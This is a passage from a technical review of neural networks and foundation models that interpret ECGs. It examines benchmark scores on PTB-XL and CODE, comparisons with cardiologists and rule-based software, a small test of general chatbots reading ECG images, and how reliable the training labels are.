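| Enlarged left atrium | 427 | 0.799 | 74.2% | 70.4% |
| Nonspecific intraventricular block | 789 | 0.766 | 33.9% | 93.2% |
| Anterior infarct | 360 | 0.635 | 81.6% | 44.7% |
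| QRS widening | 45 | 0.618 | 41.4% | 74.2% |
| Low-voltage QRS | 182 | 0.581 | 69.0% | 42.3% |

The row for normal ECGs may matter most in a clinic. The specificity of 63.9% means that the network classified as normal 36% of the recordings that were not labelled normal. Some of these may have had only trivial abnormalities, but a doctor could not use this output at this threshold to decide which recordings to leave unread.

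Detection of low-voltage QRS, where the complexes are unusually small, was little better than chance. One likely cause is that Li and colleagues z-score every recording, which removes its absolute voltage. However, the two competing networks they tested on this finding scored only 0.605 and 0.593, so problems with the PTB-XL labels may also contribute.

The network detected anterior infarct poorly but the neighbouring anteroseptal infarct well. Overlapping categories probably explain part of the gap, because a recording labelled "anteroseptal" counts as a negative for "anterior". PTB-XL has at most 4,135 recordings with anteroseptal, septal or anterolateral infarcts, about 19% of the negatives. Even ranking all of these above every true anterior infarct would have lowered the AUROC only to 0.81, so the network must also have misranked many other recordings.

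Li and colleagues report an average AUROC of 0.924 on PTB-XL, but the plain mean of their 30 published values is 0.898. The mean for the 13 findings that two competing networks also cover is 0.920, so the reported average may be based on roughly those 13 findings.

On CODE-test, ECGFounder averaged 0.981 over the six findings, against 0.980 for the Brazilian network of Ribeiro and colleagues. The Brazilian network had trained on recordings from the same telehealth service as CODE-test. On PTB-XL, which was new to both, ECGFounder was better at atrial fibrillation (0.993 against 0.925), and the Brazilian network was better at first-degree AV block (0.962 against 0.911).

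Some of these figures are more precise than the test data allow. CODE-test contains only 13 recordings with atrial fibrillation, yet Li and colleagues report a sensitivity of 99.7%, with a 95% confidence interval of 99.4% to 100%. With 13 cases, the sensitivity can only be 100% (13/13), 92.3% (12/13) or lower. For 13 out of 13, the Wilson method they name gives an interval of 77% to 100%.

In Li and colleagues' experiments, the size of the training set mattered less than the loss function. Training on the full 10 million recordings instead of 3 million raised the mean internal AUROC by only 0.002. Replacing ordinary cross-entropy with their loss for incomplete reports raised it from 0.862 to 0.920.

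### Models adapted to each dataset

Al-Masud and colleagues measured how well eight pretrained foundation models perform after further training on local data. They used 26 tasks from 12 public datasets, with 1,650 targets in total. Eleven of the tasks, on nine datasets, concern the ordinary reading of adult ECGs. Their baseline, a small state-space model (S4) trained from scratch on each dataset, reached a macro AUROC of 0.941 on PTB-XL.

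| Model | Weights | Recordings used in pretraining | Adult ECG reading, compared with the baseline |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| S4 (baseline) | 2.2 million | none | – |
| ECG-CPC | 3.8 million | 10.7 million | often better |
| ECGFounder | 33.8 million | 10.7 million | often better |
| ECG-JEPA | 87.2 million | 174,000 | often better |
| ECG-FM | 93.9 million | 1.5 million | fourth overall, sometimes level with the leaders |
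| MERL | 4.6 million | 800,000 | generally no better |
| ECGFM-KED | 9.7 million | 800,000 | generally no better |
| ST-MEM | 90.3 million | 174,000 | generally no better |
| HuBERT-ECG | 97.2 million | 9.1 million | generally no better |

Neither model size nor the amount of pretraining data predicts the ranking. ECG-CPC performed about as well as models more than 20 times its size. ECG-JEPA did well after pretraining on 174,000 recordings, while HuBERT-ECG was pretrained on 9.1 million and usually failed to beat a baseline with no pretraining.

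Two features of the comparison call for caution. Al-Masud and colleagues built ECG-CPC themselves, whereas they took the other seven models ready-made. ECG-JEPA had also been pretrained on Chapman, Ningbo and CODE-15%, which are three of the nine adult test datasets. That pretraining used no labels, but exposure to the waveforms may still have helped. ST-MEM was pretrained on the same three datasets and still did not beat the baseline.

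More importantly, every model had trained on part of each dataset before being tested on it, which limits what the scores mean. Al-Masud and colleagues trained each model on one portion of the recordings, chose the best version on a second portion and scored it on a third. The model could therefore learn the characteristics of the local machines, patients and labelling habits. A score of 0.941 on PTB-XL measures what a developer can achieve with thousands of labelled recordings from the same source, not how a finished product would perform in a new hospital whose recordings it had never trained on. Freezing the encoder does not remove this advantage, because the new output layer still learns from local labels.

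BenchECG, Lunelli and colleagues' benchmark, also adapts models before most of its tests. It covers eight datasets and ten tasks, and Lunelli and colleagues ask developers not to pretrain on any evaluation dataset. After fine-tuning, all the foundation models scored between 0.923 and 0.931 on PTB-XL and between 0.958 and 0.981 on CPSC2018. PTB-XL averages no longer seem to separate the leading models. Lunelli and colleagues conclude that foundation models have solved these standard tasks, which is too generous as a clinical judgement because a model with an average in this range could still be seriously weak on single findings.

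All these PTB-XL scores are below the S4 baseline's 0.941, but this does not show that the baseline is better than every foundation model. Both studies tested ECGFounder and ECG-JEPA, and Al-Masud and colleagues found that these models often outperformed the baseline. The gap more likely arose because the two teams scored different sets of PTB-XL labels or trained the networks differently.

Lunelli and colleagues' own model, xECG, had the best overall BenchECG score, 0.868. That score averages very different tasks, including finding heartbeats, estimating age and predicting death, so it is a poor measure of diagnostic reading. One of xECG's largest advantages was in recognising sleep apnoea from overnight recordings, where its AUROC was 0.932, compared with 0.702 for the next best foundation model. The other foundation models could process only ten seconds at a time.

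ECG-CLIP (*The Lancet Digital Health*, 2026) also has its most notable results outside ordinary ECG reading. According to ICT Health's *ECG foundation model predicts heart disease with less data*, it beat all the models in its comparison both at predicting 30-day survival after surgery or an emergency visit and at predicting atrial fibrillation from recordings with a normal rhythm. It also detected acute infarction well from a single lead, which is the result closest to ordinary reading.

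### Systems that read images of ECGs

The networks described so far need the recorded voltages, but many clinics keep only a printout or a scan. Sangha, Mortazavi and colleagues addressed this problem in 2022 in *Automated multilabel diagnosis on electrocardiographic images and signals*. They argued that clinics would have to reorganise their work to use signal-based networks, and that staff in remote places often have no access to the signals. Large collections of ECG images did not exist, as *Teaching multimodal LLMs to comprehend 12-lead electrocardiographic images* points out, so developers usually draw the images from stored voltages. Sangha and colleagues drew them in several layouts, and their network could also read layouts that were not in its training data.

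Several of the same researchers went on to build ECG-GPT, which writes a report in words. Khunte, Sangha and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-based automated interpretation of images of electrocardiograms*, describe how they trained it on 2.9 million recordings from the Yale New Haven hospitals. One transformer encodes the image, and a second, based on the language model GPT-2, produces the report. To score it, they searched the generated reports and the doctors' reports for 26 conditions. These are some of the results on 250,589 Yale recordings from patients who had supplied no training data:

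| Finding | Sensitivity | Specificity | Positive predictive value | AUROC |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Right bundle branch block | 93.5% | 99.3% | 90.9% | 0.964 |
| Left bundle branch block | 85.5% | 99.5% | 85.3% | 0.925 |
| Atrial fibrillation | 86.2% | 98.3% | 85.3% | 0.922 |
| First-degree AV block | 78.7% | 97.8% | 74.3% | 0.883 |
| Thickened right ventricle | 82.2% | 92.8% | 11.8% | 0.875 |
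| Acute infarction | 71.1% | 98.6% | 25.5% | 0.849 |
| Third-degree AV block (no atrial beats get through) | 69.3% | 99.8% | 26.0% | 0.846 |
| Wolff–Parkinson–White (an extra pathway between atria and ventricles) | 62.4% | 100.0% | 44.4% | 0.812 |
| Premature atrial beats | 61.6% | 98.9% | 77.1% | 0.802 |

According to the paper's summary, ECG-GPT's accuracy ranged from 93% to 99% across the 26 conditions. Its accuracy for acute infarction was 98.5%, but a program that never reported this rare finding would be about 99.3% accurate. ECG-GPT missed 29% of the acute infarctions, and about three in four of its infarction reports were false.

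*ECG-GPT*, a letter to the journal by Yu and Qin (2026), made a similar criticism and recommended giving more prominence to AUPRC, which was 0.18 for acute infarction and 0.10 for a thickened right ventricle. The criticism is sound, but these AUPRC values are not comparable with those of other networks. The ECG-GPT model's report either mentions a finding or does not, so there is no score to apply a different threshold to. For such a yes-or-no output, AUPRC is little more than sensitivity multiplied by positive predictive value, which for acute infarction is 0.711 × 0.255 = 0.18.

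When AUROC is calculated from a single operating point, it equals the mean of sensitivity and specificity. ECG-GPT's published AUROC of 0.922 for atrial fibrillation matches the mean of its 86.2% sensitivity and 98.3% specificity, which is about 92.2%. A network with graded scores and the same sensitivity and specificity at one threshold would normally have a higher AUROC, because AUROC also counts how well it ranks recordings on either side of that threshold. Comparing ECG-GPT's 0.922 with ECGFounder's 0.993 on PTB-XL therefore exaggerates the difference between the two systems. Sensitivity and specificity give a fairer comparison. On PTB-XL, Khunte and colleagues report 93.1% sensitivity and 98.1% specificity for ECG-GPT in detecting atrial fibrillation, against 96.9% and 98.2% for ECGFounder.

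ECG-GPT was sometimes less accurate on images from real clinics than on images drawn from voltages. At Mount Sinai in New York, it detected 77.6% of left anterior fascicular blocks (a block in one branch of the left bundle) on drawn images, but only 45.3% on the hospital's own images. The two sets contained different recordings, so the image format may not be the only reason for the difference. On hospital images from Houston, sensitivity for premature atrial beats was 30.8%, and only 13.9% of its reports of premature ventricular beats were correct, compared with 79.9% at Yale. It still detected atrial fibrillation well in Houston, with a sensitivity of 83.7% and a positive predictive value of 80.1%.

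### Why headline scores mislead

An average score can depend more on which findings are tested than on which network is used. ECGFounder averaged 0.920 over 150 labels in the hospitals that had supplied its training data, and 0.981 over six labels in Brazil. The higher score doesn't show that it reads Brazilian ECGs better, because those six findings are among the easier ones, while the longer list includes sinus pauses and comparisons with recordings the network was never given.

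Scores also vary within a single dataset. PTB-XL sorts its labels into several groups, and researchers often report results for only one, so a network's published score depends on which group they chose. When Li and colleagues froze ECGFounder and trained a linear layer on PTB-XL, the AUROC was 0.936 for rhythm labels, 0.912 for broad diagnostic categories, 0.880 for finer diagnostic categories and 0.825 for labels that describe the shape of the waves.

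Two datasets can also define the same diagnosis differently. ECG-GPT's reports of sinus bradycardia were correct 90.2% of the time at Yale but only 10.9% of the time in the Brazilian CODE recordings. The most likely reason is that the CODE labels appear to require a heart rate below 50 beats per minute, while many US hospitals use 60. A report of bradycardia in a patient with a rate of 55 would then be a true positive at Yale and a false positive in CODE. The AUROC barely changed, falling from 0.931 to 0.922. Khunte and colleagues call the Brazilian dataset CODE15, but its 2.2 million recordings are nearly all of CODE, not the 15% subset.

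Labels with nearly the same meaning can also distort scores. First-degree AV block appears in 7.3% of the Yale training recordings but only 0.5% of the Harvard-Emory ones, a gap that differences between patients can hardly explain. The Harvard-Emory list also has a label called "with prolonged AV conduction", which describes much the same thing and is almost as common. A recording with one label counts as a negative for the other, so a network can lose marks for a correct answer.

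Easy normal recordings also raise the score. Suppose a test set has 100 recordings with left bundle branch block, 800 plainly normal ones and 100 with a wide QRS complex for some other reason. A network ranks every case of left bundle branch block above every normal recording but does no better than chance at separating it from the other wide complexes. Its AUROC is (800 × 1 + 100 × 0.5) / 900 = 0.94. If the test set had only 100 normal recordings, the same network would score (100 × 1 + 100 × 0.5) / 200 = 0.75. Doctors need help mainly with the look-alikes, and the network is no better than chance on those in either test set. Real test sets contain many easy negatives. In PTB-XL, 45% of the recordings have the label "normal ECG", and in CODE-test at least 81% have none of the six findings.

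A pooled average can be high even when a system has no diagnostic ability. Suppose one finding is present in 50 of 100 recordings and another in only 1. A system that ignores the ECG and always outputs each finding's frequency, 0.50 and 0.01, gives every recording the same score for a given finding. Ties count as half, so the AUROC is 0.5 for both findings, and the macro average is also 0.5.

Pooling puts all 200 answers in one list, with 51 positives and 149 negatives. AUROC now also compares positives for one finding with negatives for the other:

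| Score of the positive | Score of the negative | Number of pairs | Credit per pair | Total credit |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.50 | 0.01 | 50 × 99 = 4,950 | 1 | 4,950 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 50 × 50 = 2,500 | 0.5 | 1,250 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 × 99 = 99 | 0.5 | 49.5 |
| 0.01 | 0.50 | 1 × 50 = 50 | 0 | 0 |
| All pairs | | 7,599 | | 6,249.5 |

The pooled AUROC is 6,249.5 / 7,599 = 0.82. The system gets this score only because its outputs reflect that the first finding is more common than the second. Adding more rare findings raises the score further. With nine rare findings instead of one, each present in 1 of the 100 recordings, the pooled AUROC is 0.90, even though the system still cannot tell one patient from another.

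A macro average avoids this error, but a few rare cases can shift it noticeably. Li and colleagues counted 27 recordings in PTB-XL with supraventricular tachycardia, a fast rhythm that starts above the ventricles. A test set containing one tenth of PTB-XL would include about three. If the network ranked one of the three last instead of first, the AUROC for that finding would fall by a third, and a macro average over 71 findings would fall by about 0.005. That drop is more than half the 0.008 gap between the best and worst fine-tuned foundation models on PTB-XL in BenchECG.

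## Do they read ECGs better than doctors and existing software?

On common rhythm and conduction findings, the best networks read an isolated tracing about as accurately as experienced cardiologists and probably more accurately than doctors in training. They make fewer serious errors than the rule-based programs that researchers have tested against them. General-purpose chatbots that accept images do much worse. But most comparisons with doctors used fewer than a thousand recordings, so claims about individual findings often depend on a few dozen cases or fewer.

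### What makes a comparison fair

The doctor and the network should read the same recordings. McNemar's test then compares them using only the recordings that one gets right and the other gets wrong. Suppose both are right on 900 of 1,000 recordings and both are wrong on 60, which leaves 40. If the network is right on 25 of these and the doctor on 15, chance could easily explain the difference (p = 0.15). A split of 30 to 10 would be much harder to explain by chance (p = 0.002).

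Experts who are not among the doctors being tested should set the reference standard. A cardiologist who helped set it will tend to agree with it, and so will a program whose printed reading the experts could see. Developers should also fix each of the model's thresholds before they see the test results. Otherwise they can pick the one that works best on those recordings, an advantage the doctors do not have.

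The comparison also depends on the conditions under which the readers work. A hospital doctor usually knows why the patient came in and can look up an earlier ECG, whereas readers in a study may get only the tracing. Study readers may, however, have more time than a doctor on a busy shift.

How a network compares with doctors also depends on which doctors take part. Chang (2021) trained a network to recognise 12 rhythms on 12-lead ECGs, and three electrophysiologists (heart rhythm specialists) set the reference standard. *Revolutionizing electrocardiography*, a review by Qayyum, Iftikhar and colleagues (2025), reports that the network's accuracy was 90%, compared with 83% for cardiologists, 73% for emergency physicians and 55% for internists.

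### The founding studies

Hannun, Rajpurkar and colleagues (2019) made an early claim of expert performance in *Cardiologist-level arrhythmia detection and classification in ambulatory electrocardiograms*. Their network had an average F1 of 0.837 for 12 rhythm classes, against 0.780 for cardiologists. The 328 test recordings came from a single-lead patch that patients wore for about 11 days on average. The result therefore does not show how well the network would detect infarction or other findings that need several leads. Qayyum and colleagues nevertheless describe the data as standard ECGs, under the heading "AI outperforms expert cardiologists".

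Ribeiro and colleagues extended the approach to twelve leads and six findings. They compared their network with two fourth-year cardiology residents, two emergency residents and two medical students. Each pair split the 827 test recordings equally between them. In *Decoding 2.3 million ECGs* (2024), Lu, Zhu and colleagues later tested a newer network and two senior cardiologists on the same recordings. The table gives F1 scores.

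| Finding | Cases | Cardiology residents | Senior cardiologist 1 | Senior cardiologist 2 | Ribeiro network | Lu network |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| First-degree AV block | 28 | 0.776 | 0.828 | 0.926 | 0.897 | 0.966 |
| Right bundle branch block | 34 | 0.917 | 0.957 | 0.971 | 0.944 | 0.971 |
| Left bundle branch block | 30 | 0.947 | 0.966 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.949 |
| Sinus bradycardia | 16 | 0.882 | 0.897 | 0.897 | 0.882 | 0.865 |
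| Atrial fibrillation | 13 | 0.769 | 0.870 | 0.889 | 0.870 | 1.000 |
| Sinus tachycardia | 36 | 0.882 | 0.896 | 0.930 | 0.960 | 0.933 |
| All six, pooled | 157 | 0.876 | 0.908 | 0.945 | 0.938 | 0.948 |

According to the summary of the 2020 paper, the network outperformed the cardiology residents. There was little evidence for single findings, however, such as atrial fibrillation, which had only 13 cases. The network and the residents each detected 10 of them. The network raised no false alarms and the residents raised three, which accounts for the whole difference between their F1 scores of 0.870 and 0.769. The students detected 12 cases, more than anyone else in that study, but raised nine false alarms.

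Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that their statistical tests showed no significant difference for most findings. For each finding, they used the threshold that gave the highest F1 score. They appear to have chosen these thresholds on the test recordings, which would favour the network.

Pooling the six findings gives a firmer result. The Ribeiro network's 95% interval is 0.910 to 0.961, which hardly overlaps with the residents' 0.830 to 0.915. The senior cardiologists did about as well as the networks, but they were probably the same two whose readings formed the reference standard. If so, every diagnosis they agreed on counted as correct by definition, which makes the networks' similar performance more impressive than it looks.

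*Automatic multilabel electrocardiogram diagnosis of heart rhythm or conduction abnormalities* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) compared a network with a much larger group of readers, 53 physicians from cardiology departments. The network was trained on recordings from Tongji Hospital in Wuhan, and the comparison covered 828 recordings and 21 classes. The main measure was the exact match, which counts a reading as correct only if the whole list of findings is right, so a reader who correctly reports atrial fibrillation but misses a left bundle branch block gets no credit.

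| Reader | Exact matches | Mean F1 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Physicians, 0–6 years of experience | 552 (67%) | 0.789 |
| Physicians, 7–12 years | 571 (69%) | 0.815 |
| Physicians, more than 12 years | 621 (75%) | 0.831 |
| Network | 658 (80%) | 0.887 |

The network outscored the average of the most experienced group by 37 recordings, but some individuals in that group may have outscored the network. If each recording had one finding, the 21 classes would average about 39 cases each, with fewer in the rarer classes.

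The mix of cases was also unusual. *Test dataset for: Automatic multi-label ECG diagnosis* (Yuan, 2020) includes some recordings from 24-hour monitors and some episodes of fast rhythm recorded with equipment for electrophysiology procedures. Its classes include several rare rhythms but not right bundle branch block, infarction or enlarged chambers. The result therefore covers only some rhythm and conduction problems, in proportions that a clinic would not see.

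Hughes, Olgin and colleagues published the broadest of these early comparisons in *JAMA Cardiology* in 2021 and describe it in *Explainable AI for ECGs*. They used almost a million recordings from the University of California, San Francisco, and covered 38 diagnoses. On 91,440 test recordings, the network's AUROC against the cardiologists' routine diagnoses was at least 0.960 for 32 of the 38. It was lowest for ST elevation (0.870), one of the most urgent findings, and misplaced electrodes (0.841).

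That first test could not show whether the network was better than the cardiologists, because their diagnoses were the reference standard. For a second test, three electrophysiologists agreed on a diagnosis for each recording. Hughes and colleagues then scored the network, the original cardiologist's diagnosis and the unedited reading from GE Healthcare's MUSE system against this consensus. The network had the highest average F1 in all five groups of findings, with averages weighted by how common each finding was. Cardiologists did better on four diagnoses:

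| Finding | Network F1 | Cardiologist F1 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Atrial fibrillation | 0.847 | 0.881 |
| Premature ventricular beats | 0.786 | 0.800 |
| Wolff–Parkinson–White | 0.800 | 0.842 |
| Junctional rhythm (starts near the AV node) | 0.526 | 0.727 |

The scores for the rarer diagnoses probably come from very few cases. F1 is twice the number of correct detections, divided by that doubled number plus all false alarms and misses. A score of 0.526 therefore fits five correct detections and nine errors (10/19), and 0.727 fits four correct detections and three errors (8/11). Larger counts could give the same rounded scores, but most of the other published scores for single diagnoses also match simple fractions. If the counts are this small, one or two recordings could reverse the order of the scores.

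### Networks and rule-based software

Hughes and colleagues found that their network had a higher F1 than the GE reading for every diagnosis except supraventricular tachycardia, where the network scored 0.696 and GE scored 0.714. *An artificial intelligence–enabled ECG algorithm for comprehensive ECG interpretation* (Kashou, Mulpuru and colleagues, 2021) compared whole reports instead. Three electrophysiologists graded three readings of each of 500 random Mayo Clinic recordings, without knowing the source of each reading. The readings were from GE's 12SL program, a network with 66 diagnostic codes, and a cardiologist, who gave the final reading.

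| Reading | No changes needed | Minor edits | Major edits |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 12SL | 63.9% | 22.7% | 13.5% |
| Network | 70.5% | 21.3% | 8.2% |
| Cardiologist | 74.5% | 19.5% | 6.0% |

This is some of the best evidence that networks improve on conventional software, because the recordings were a random sample and nobody removed the difficult ones. All three graders ranked the readings in the same order, but they differed widely in strictness. One wanted major edits to 10.6% of the cardiologists' readings and another to only 2.8%, a larger gap than the one between the network and the cardiologists. After correction for multiple comparisons, the overall grades of the network and the cardiologists did not differ statistically significantly (p = 0.074).

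The graders never saw 205 of the 500 recordings, because the 12SL program, the network and the cardiologists had given identical readings, which Kashou and colleagues counted as correct. This is risky because all three could share a mistake. Cardiologists normally start from the program's reading, and the network learned from Mayo's archive of past readings. Among the 295 recordings that the graders did see, they wanted major edits to 23% of the 12SL readings, 14% of the network's and 10% of the cardiologists'. Some of these edits were less serious than "major" suggests, such as when a reading said "bundle branch block" without specifying the right bundle.

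Herman and colleagues report larger gains for their system of six networks, which covers 20 patterns. Herman is a co-founder and the chief medical officer of Powerful Medical, a company in Bratislava, and five co-authors are its employees. Their comparison with 12SL used 1,946 recordings from a Belgian heart centre in Aalst. These are some of the results:

| Finding | Cases | Sensitivity, networks | Sensitivity, 12SL | Specificity, networks | Specificity, 12SL |
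|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Paced rhythm | 242 | 97.9% | 70.2% | 98.3% | 99.8% |
| Left bundle branch block | 126 | 92.9% | 89.7% | 98.6% | 99.3% |
| Atrial fibrillation | 100 | 93.0% | 88.0% | 99.6% | 98.4% |
| Higher-degree AV block | 100 | 76.0% | 36.0% | 92.6% | 99.3% |
| Left posterior fascicular block | 74 | 86.5% | 33.8% | 97.1% | 98.5% |
| Left axis deviation | 35 | 65.7% | 71.4% | 99.0% | 95.9% |
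| Suspected heart attack with ST elevation | 31 | 100.0% | 83.9% | 98.8% | 100.0% |

Herman and colleagues conclude that the networks were significantly better for 13 of the 20 patterns, but the published confidence intervals are too narrow. For heart attacks with ST elevation, 12SL detected 26 of 31 cases. The published interval for its sensitivity is 78.7% to 89.1%, which matches a calculation using all 192 recordings in that part of the test. Sensitivity depends only on the 31 recordings with the finding, which give an interval of about 67% to 93%. The networks detected all 31 cases, but the difference from 12SL has a p-value of 0.06 by McNemar's test, just above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance. The gains for paced rhythms, higher-degree AV block and left posterior fascicular block were much larger and cannot plausibly be due to chance.

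Those gains are surprising, because the networks were trained on 12SL's own labels. The threshold may explain them. Suppose 12SL detects a third of the cases of left posterior fascicular block and misses the rest more or less at random. A network trained on these labels would then give a typical true case a score of about 0.33, and recordings that look quite different a score near zero. With a threshold of 0.2, the network would detect most of the cases that 12SL missed. If 12SL always missed the same type of case, the network would learn to miss it too.

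The study has other limitations as a comparison with current software. Herman and colleagues used the 2005 version of 12SL, which GE has since updated. The recordings in this comparison came from the same hospital as all the training data, though from different patients. The networks also had lower specificity than 12SL on several findings, so part of their advantage in sensitivity may reflect a lower threshold for reporting a finding. For higher-degree AV block, for example, the networks raised 11 false alarms among 149 recordings, while 12SL raised one.

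Rule-based software also does well at some tasks, which leaves neural networks little room to do better. *Validity of Computer-interpreted "Normal" and "Otherwise Normal" ECG* examined 2,275 emergency patients whose first ECG had been read as normal or otherwise normal by the 12SL program. Cardiologists agreed in 96.7% of cases and found no heart attack with ST elevation among the rest. None of the patients had a discharge diagnosis of heart attack or unstable angina. Some heart attacks leave the first ECG normal, so the absence of these diagnoses must partly reflect that the patients were at low risk.

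### General-purpose language models

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini can describe a photograph of an ECG, though their developers did not build them to do so. Stelling and colleagues tested five models in a study published in April 2026: OpenAI's ChatGPT-5.3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 and xAI's Grok 4.1. Each model saw 13 ECGs five times, in separate conversations. It had to estimate the heart rate and answer six multiple-choice questions, such as whether the rhythm was regular and whether the QRS complex was wide.

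Across the six questions, the models' accuracy ranged from 52.3% (Claude) to 64.9% (ERNIE). Always giving the most common answer to each question, without looking at the ECG, would have scored 75.6%. The models were most accurate on QRS width (66% to 91%) and least accurate on the ST segment and T wave (20% to 42%), where doctors look for signs of a heart attack. The average error in heart rate ranged from 15 beats per minute for ChatGPT to 47 for Grok. Conventional software calculates the rate from the intervals between beats and usually gets it right on a clean tracing.

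Stelling and colleagues repeated each question to test whether a model gave the same answer to the same ECG. They measured this with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect consistency and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. ERNIE had the highest accuracy but an average kappa of only 0.03. A model can get both results without using the ECG. Eleven of the 13 rhythms were regular, so a model that answered "regular" at random 90% of the time would be right in about 78% of cases, with a kappa near zero. Claude was the most consistent, with a kappa of 0.73, but the least accurate, so it often repeated the same mistake.

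Stelling and colleagues suggest that these models compress an image so heavily that small shifts in the ST segment disappear, while a wide QRS complex remains visible. This is plausible, but they did not test it. The study is also too small to rank the models, because it used only 13 ECGs, one of which showed ST elevation.

The choice of test ECGs can greatly change the result. In *Pilot Study Comparing Emergency Physician and Artificial Intelligence-supported Interpretations of Electrocardiograms* (2026), ChatGPT-4 agreed with an experienced emergency physician on 18 of 20 ECGs. These were teaching examples from two public websites, so they showed typical patterns and may have been in the model's training data. In an earlier study cited in that paper, ChatGPT-4 was right on only 31% of 130 ECGs from clinical practice. The two studies scored answers differently, but that is unlikely to explain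 such a large gap.

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have since released stronger models. No comparable ECG test of them seems to have been published, so the April results may underestimate what chatbots can now do. Those results also don't measure the performance of networks trained specifically on ECGs, including those that read images.

### How far "cardiologist-level" holds

The claim is best supported for common rhythm and conduction findings, where several teams in different countries found that networks did as well as cardiologists or slightly better. Neither Ribeiro and colleagues nor Zhu and colleagues tested for heart attacks or enlarged chambers. Hughes and colleagues did, and their network did better than the cardiologists, but its average F1 was only 0.674 for infarction and 0.598 for chamber findings. Cardiologists often disagree with an expert panel on these findings, so doing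 better than them is only weak evidence that a network is accurate.

In *Performance of a convolutional neural network derived from an ECG database*, a network detected 86% of infarctions and physicians detected 67%. The network's specificity was also higher, at 76% compared with 67%, but it still raised a false alarm for about one in four people without an infarction.

Test sets that leave out difficult recordings make any reader look better. Herman and colleagues removed every recording on which their two cardiologists disagreed, and acknowledge that this may have excluded more complex cases. Disputed recordings are also the ones on which a doctor would most want a second opinion. If experts agree on 80% of recordings, and a network is right on 98% of those but only 60% of the rest, its accuracy is about 90% on all recordings but 98% on a test set that excludes the disputed ones.

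Showing that a network is better than a cardiologist, or even no worse, is hard when a test set has few positive recordings. Suppose a network has a true sensitivity of 95% for atrial fibrillation, a cardiologist has 90%, and their errors are unrelated. A study would need about 440 recordings with atrial fibrillation to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the 5% significance level. If atrial fibrillation were as frequent as in the Brazilian test set, researchers would need about 28,000 consecutive recordings to find that many, and that test set had 827. Researchers can reduce the total by adding positive cases, as Herman and colleagues did, but the positive predictive value then no longer applies to ordinary patients.

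Two readers can have the same F1 score without being equally safe. Averages across findings usually give a missed heart attack the same weight as a missed axis deviation, and none of the main comparisons weighted errors by how much they would harm patients.

Finally, cardiologists do more than name the patterns on one tracing. In the Mayo Clinic study, the cardiologists had the patient's clinical information when they wrote their readings but the graders did not, so a grader could have marked down a statement that made sense only with the patient's history. Unlike a network given a single recording, a doctor with last year's ECG can also tell whether a left bundle branch block is new, which may change how urgently a patient with chest pain needs treatment.

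## How reliable are the diagnoses they are trained and tested on?

A network's score measures how well it agrees with its labels, and the labels contain errors. In most large ECG datasets, the labels come from routine hospital reports, many of which began as readings by rule-based software. Cardiologists agree closely on bundle branch blocks, but less on first-degree AV block, changes in the ST segment and T wave, and borderline findings. When a finding is rare, even fairly accurate labels can make a perfect system score poorly.

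### Where the labels come from

The least reliable labels are statements printed by ECG software. They cost nothing, but a network trained on them learns the software's mistakes along with its rules. A clinician's routine report is more reliable because a trained person has looked at the tracing, though often quickly and with the software's reading in front of them. If the report is free text, a program has to extract the labels, which adds errors. Labels are more reliable still when several experts read the tracing independently and then settle their disagreements.

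The strongest evidence for a diagnosis comes from a test that does not depend on the ECG. Coronary angiography, an X-ray examination of the heart's arteries, can show whether a clot has closed one of them. An electrophysiology study, which records electrical signals from inside the heart, can locate where a fast rhythm starts. Some findings do not need such a test. Abreu and colleagues point out that a long QT interval is simply a measurement and that atrial fibrillation is a disease doctors diagnose mainly from the ECG, but that an acute infarction needs confirmation by other means.

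| Dataset | Source of the labels |
|---|---|
| MIMIC-IV-ECG | Rule-based software; about three quarters of the recordings also have a cardiologist's report |
| Harvard-Emory | Technicians and cardiologists, working with 12SL |
| PTB-XL | A cardiologist (67% of first reports) or the ECG machine (31%), often with a later check |
| CODE | One cardiologist's free-text report, combined with the output of the University of Glasgow's ECG program |
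| CODE-II | One cardiologist, choosing from 66 classes |
| CODE-test | Two cardiologists, with a third for disagreements |
| CODE-II-test | Several cardiologists, with a majority rule |
| EchoNext | Ultrasound scans of the heart |

None of these label sets comes from angiography or electrophysiology studies, and the ultrasound labels in EchoNext concern the heart's structure and pumping. Berger, Prakah-Asante and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, surveyed 28 papers on pretrained ECG networks, 25 of which included PTB-XL, CPSC2018 or a collection built from Chapman and Ningbo in their tests. The labels in these datasets describe what a reader sees on the tracing, so a high score for infarction shows that the network agrees with the reader, but not that an artery was blocked.

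Papers can describe the same labels differently. Li and colleagues call the Harvard-Emory labels expert annotations, while *Memorisation bias in medical AI* (2026) attributes them to a semi-automated diagnosis system. Both descriptions fit, because staff selected statements that the 12SL program offered. Al-Masud and colleagues describe the labels of all nine adult datasets in their benchmark as cardiologists' statements, but this is only partly true of PTB-XL and CODE-15%.

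Wagner, Strodthoff and colleagues (2020) could confirm that a person had checked the labels of 73.7% of the recordings in PTB-XL (*PTB-XL, a large publicly available electrocardiography dataset*). They reserved two of the dataset's ten parts for such recordings and recommend one of these for testing. A second cardiologist also checked many recordings, but did so by reviewing the first reading, not by making an independent one. *A community effort to assess and improve computerized interpretation* describes a similar routine at four Chinese hospitals, where a technician annotated each recording and a doctor reviewed the annotation. A reviewer who sees the first answer will probably overlook some errors that an independent reader would catch.

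PTB-XL also records how certain a diagnosis was, based on the wording of the report. An infarct is given a likelihood of 15% if the wording is "cannot rule out", 50% if it is "probably" and 100% if it is "consistent with". A developer who converts these likelihoods into yes-or-no labels without a cut-off treats all three diagnoses as equally definite.

Diagnoses can also be hard to extract from free-text reports. Ribeiro and colleagues tested their program for extracting them on 4,557 reports that a cardiologist had labelled by hand. Its F1 was 0.993 for atrial fibrillation but only 0.729 for first-degree AV block. In MIMIC-IV-ECG, the cardiologists' reports also mention medication changes, earlier scans and the patient's history. *TRACE* (2026) discards 115,020 of 609,272 recordings (19%) because their reports contain no usable description of the ECG.

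The Brazilian service replaced free text with fixed diagnostic classes in 2018. Cardiologists can now correct the Glasgow program's measurements before the software offers them only the classes that fit. This prevents slips such as reporting a slow rhythm at 80 beats per minute. But if a cardiologist misses a wrong measurement, the software may not offer the right diagnosis.

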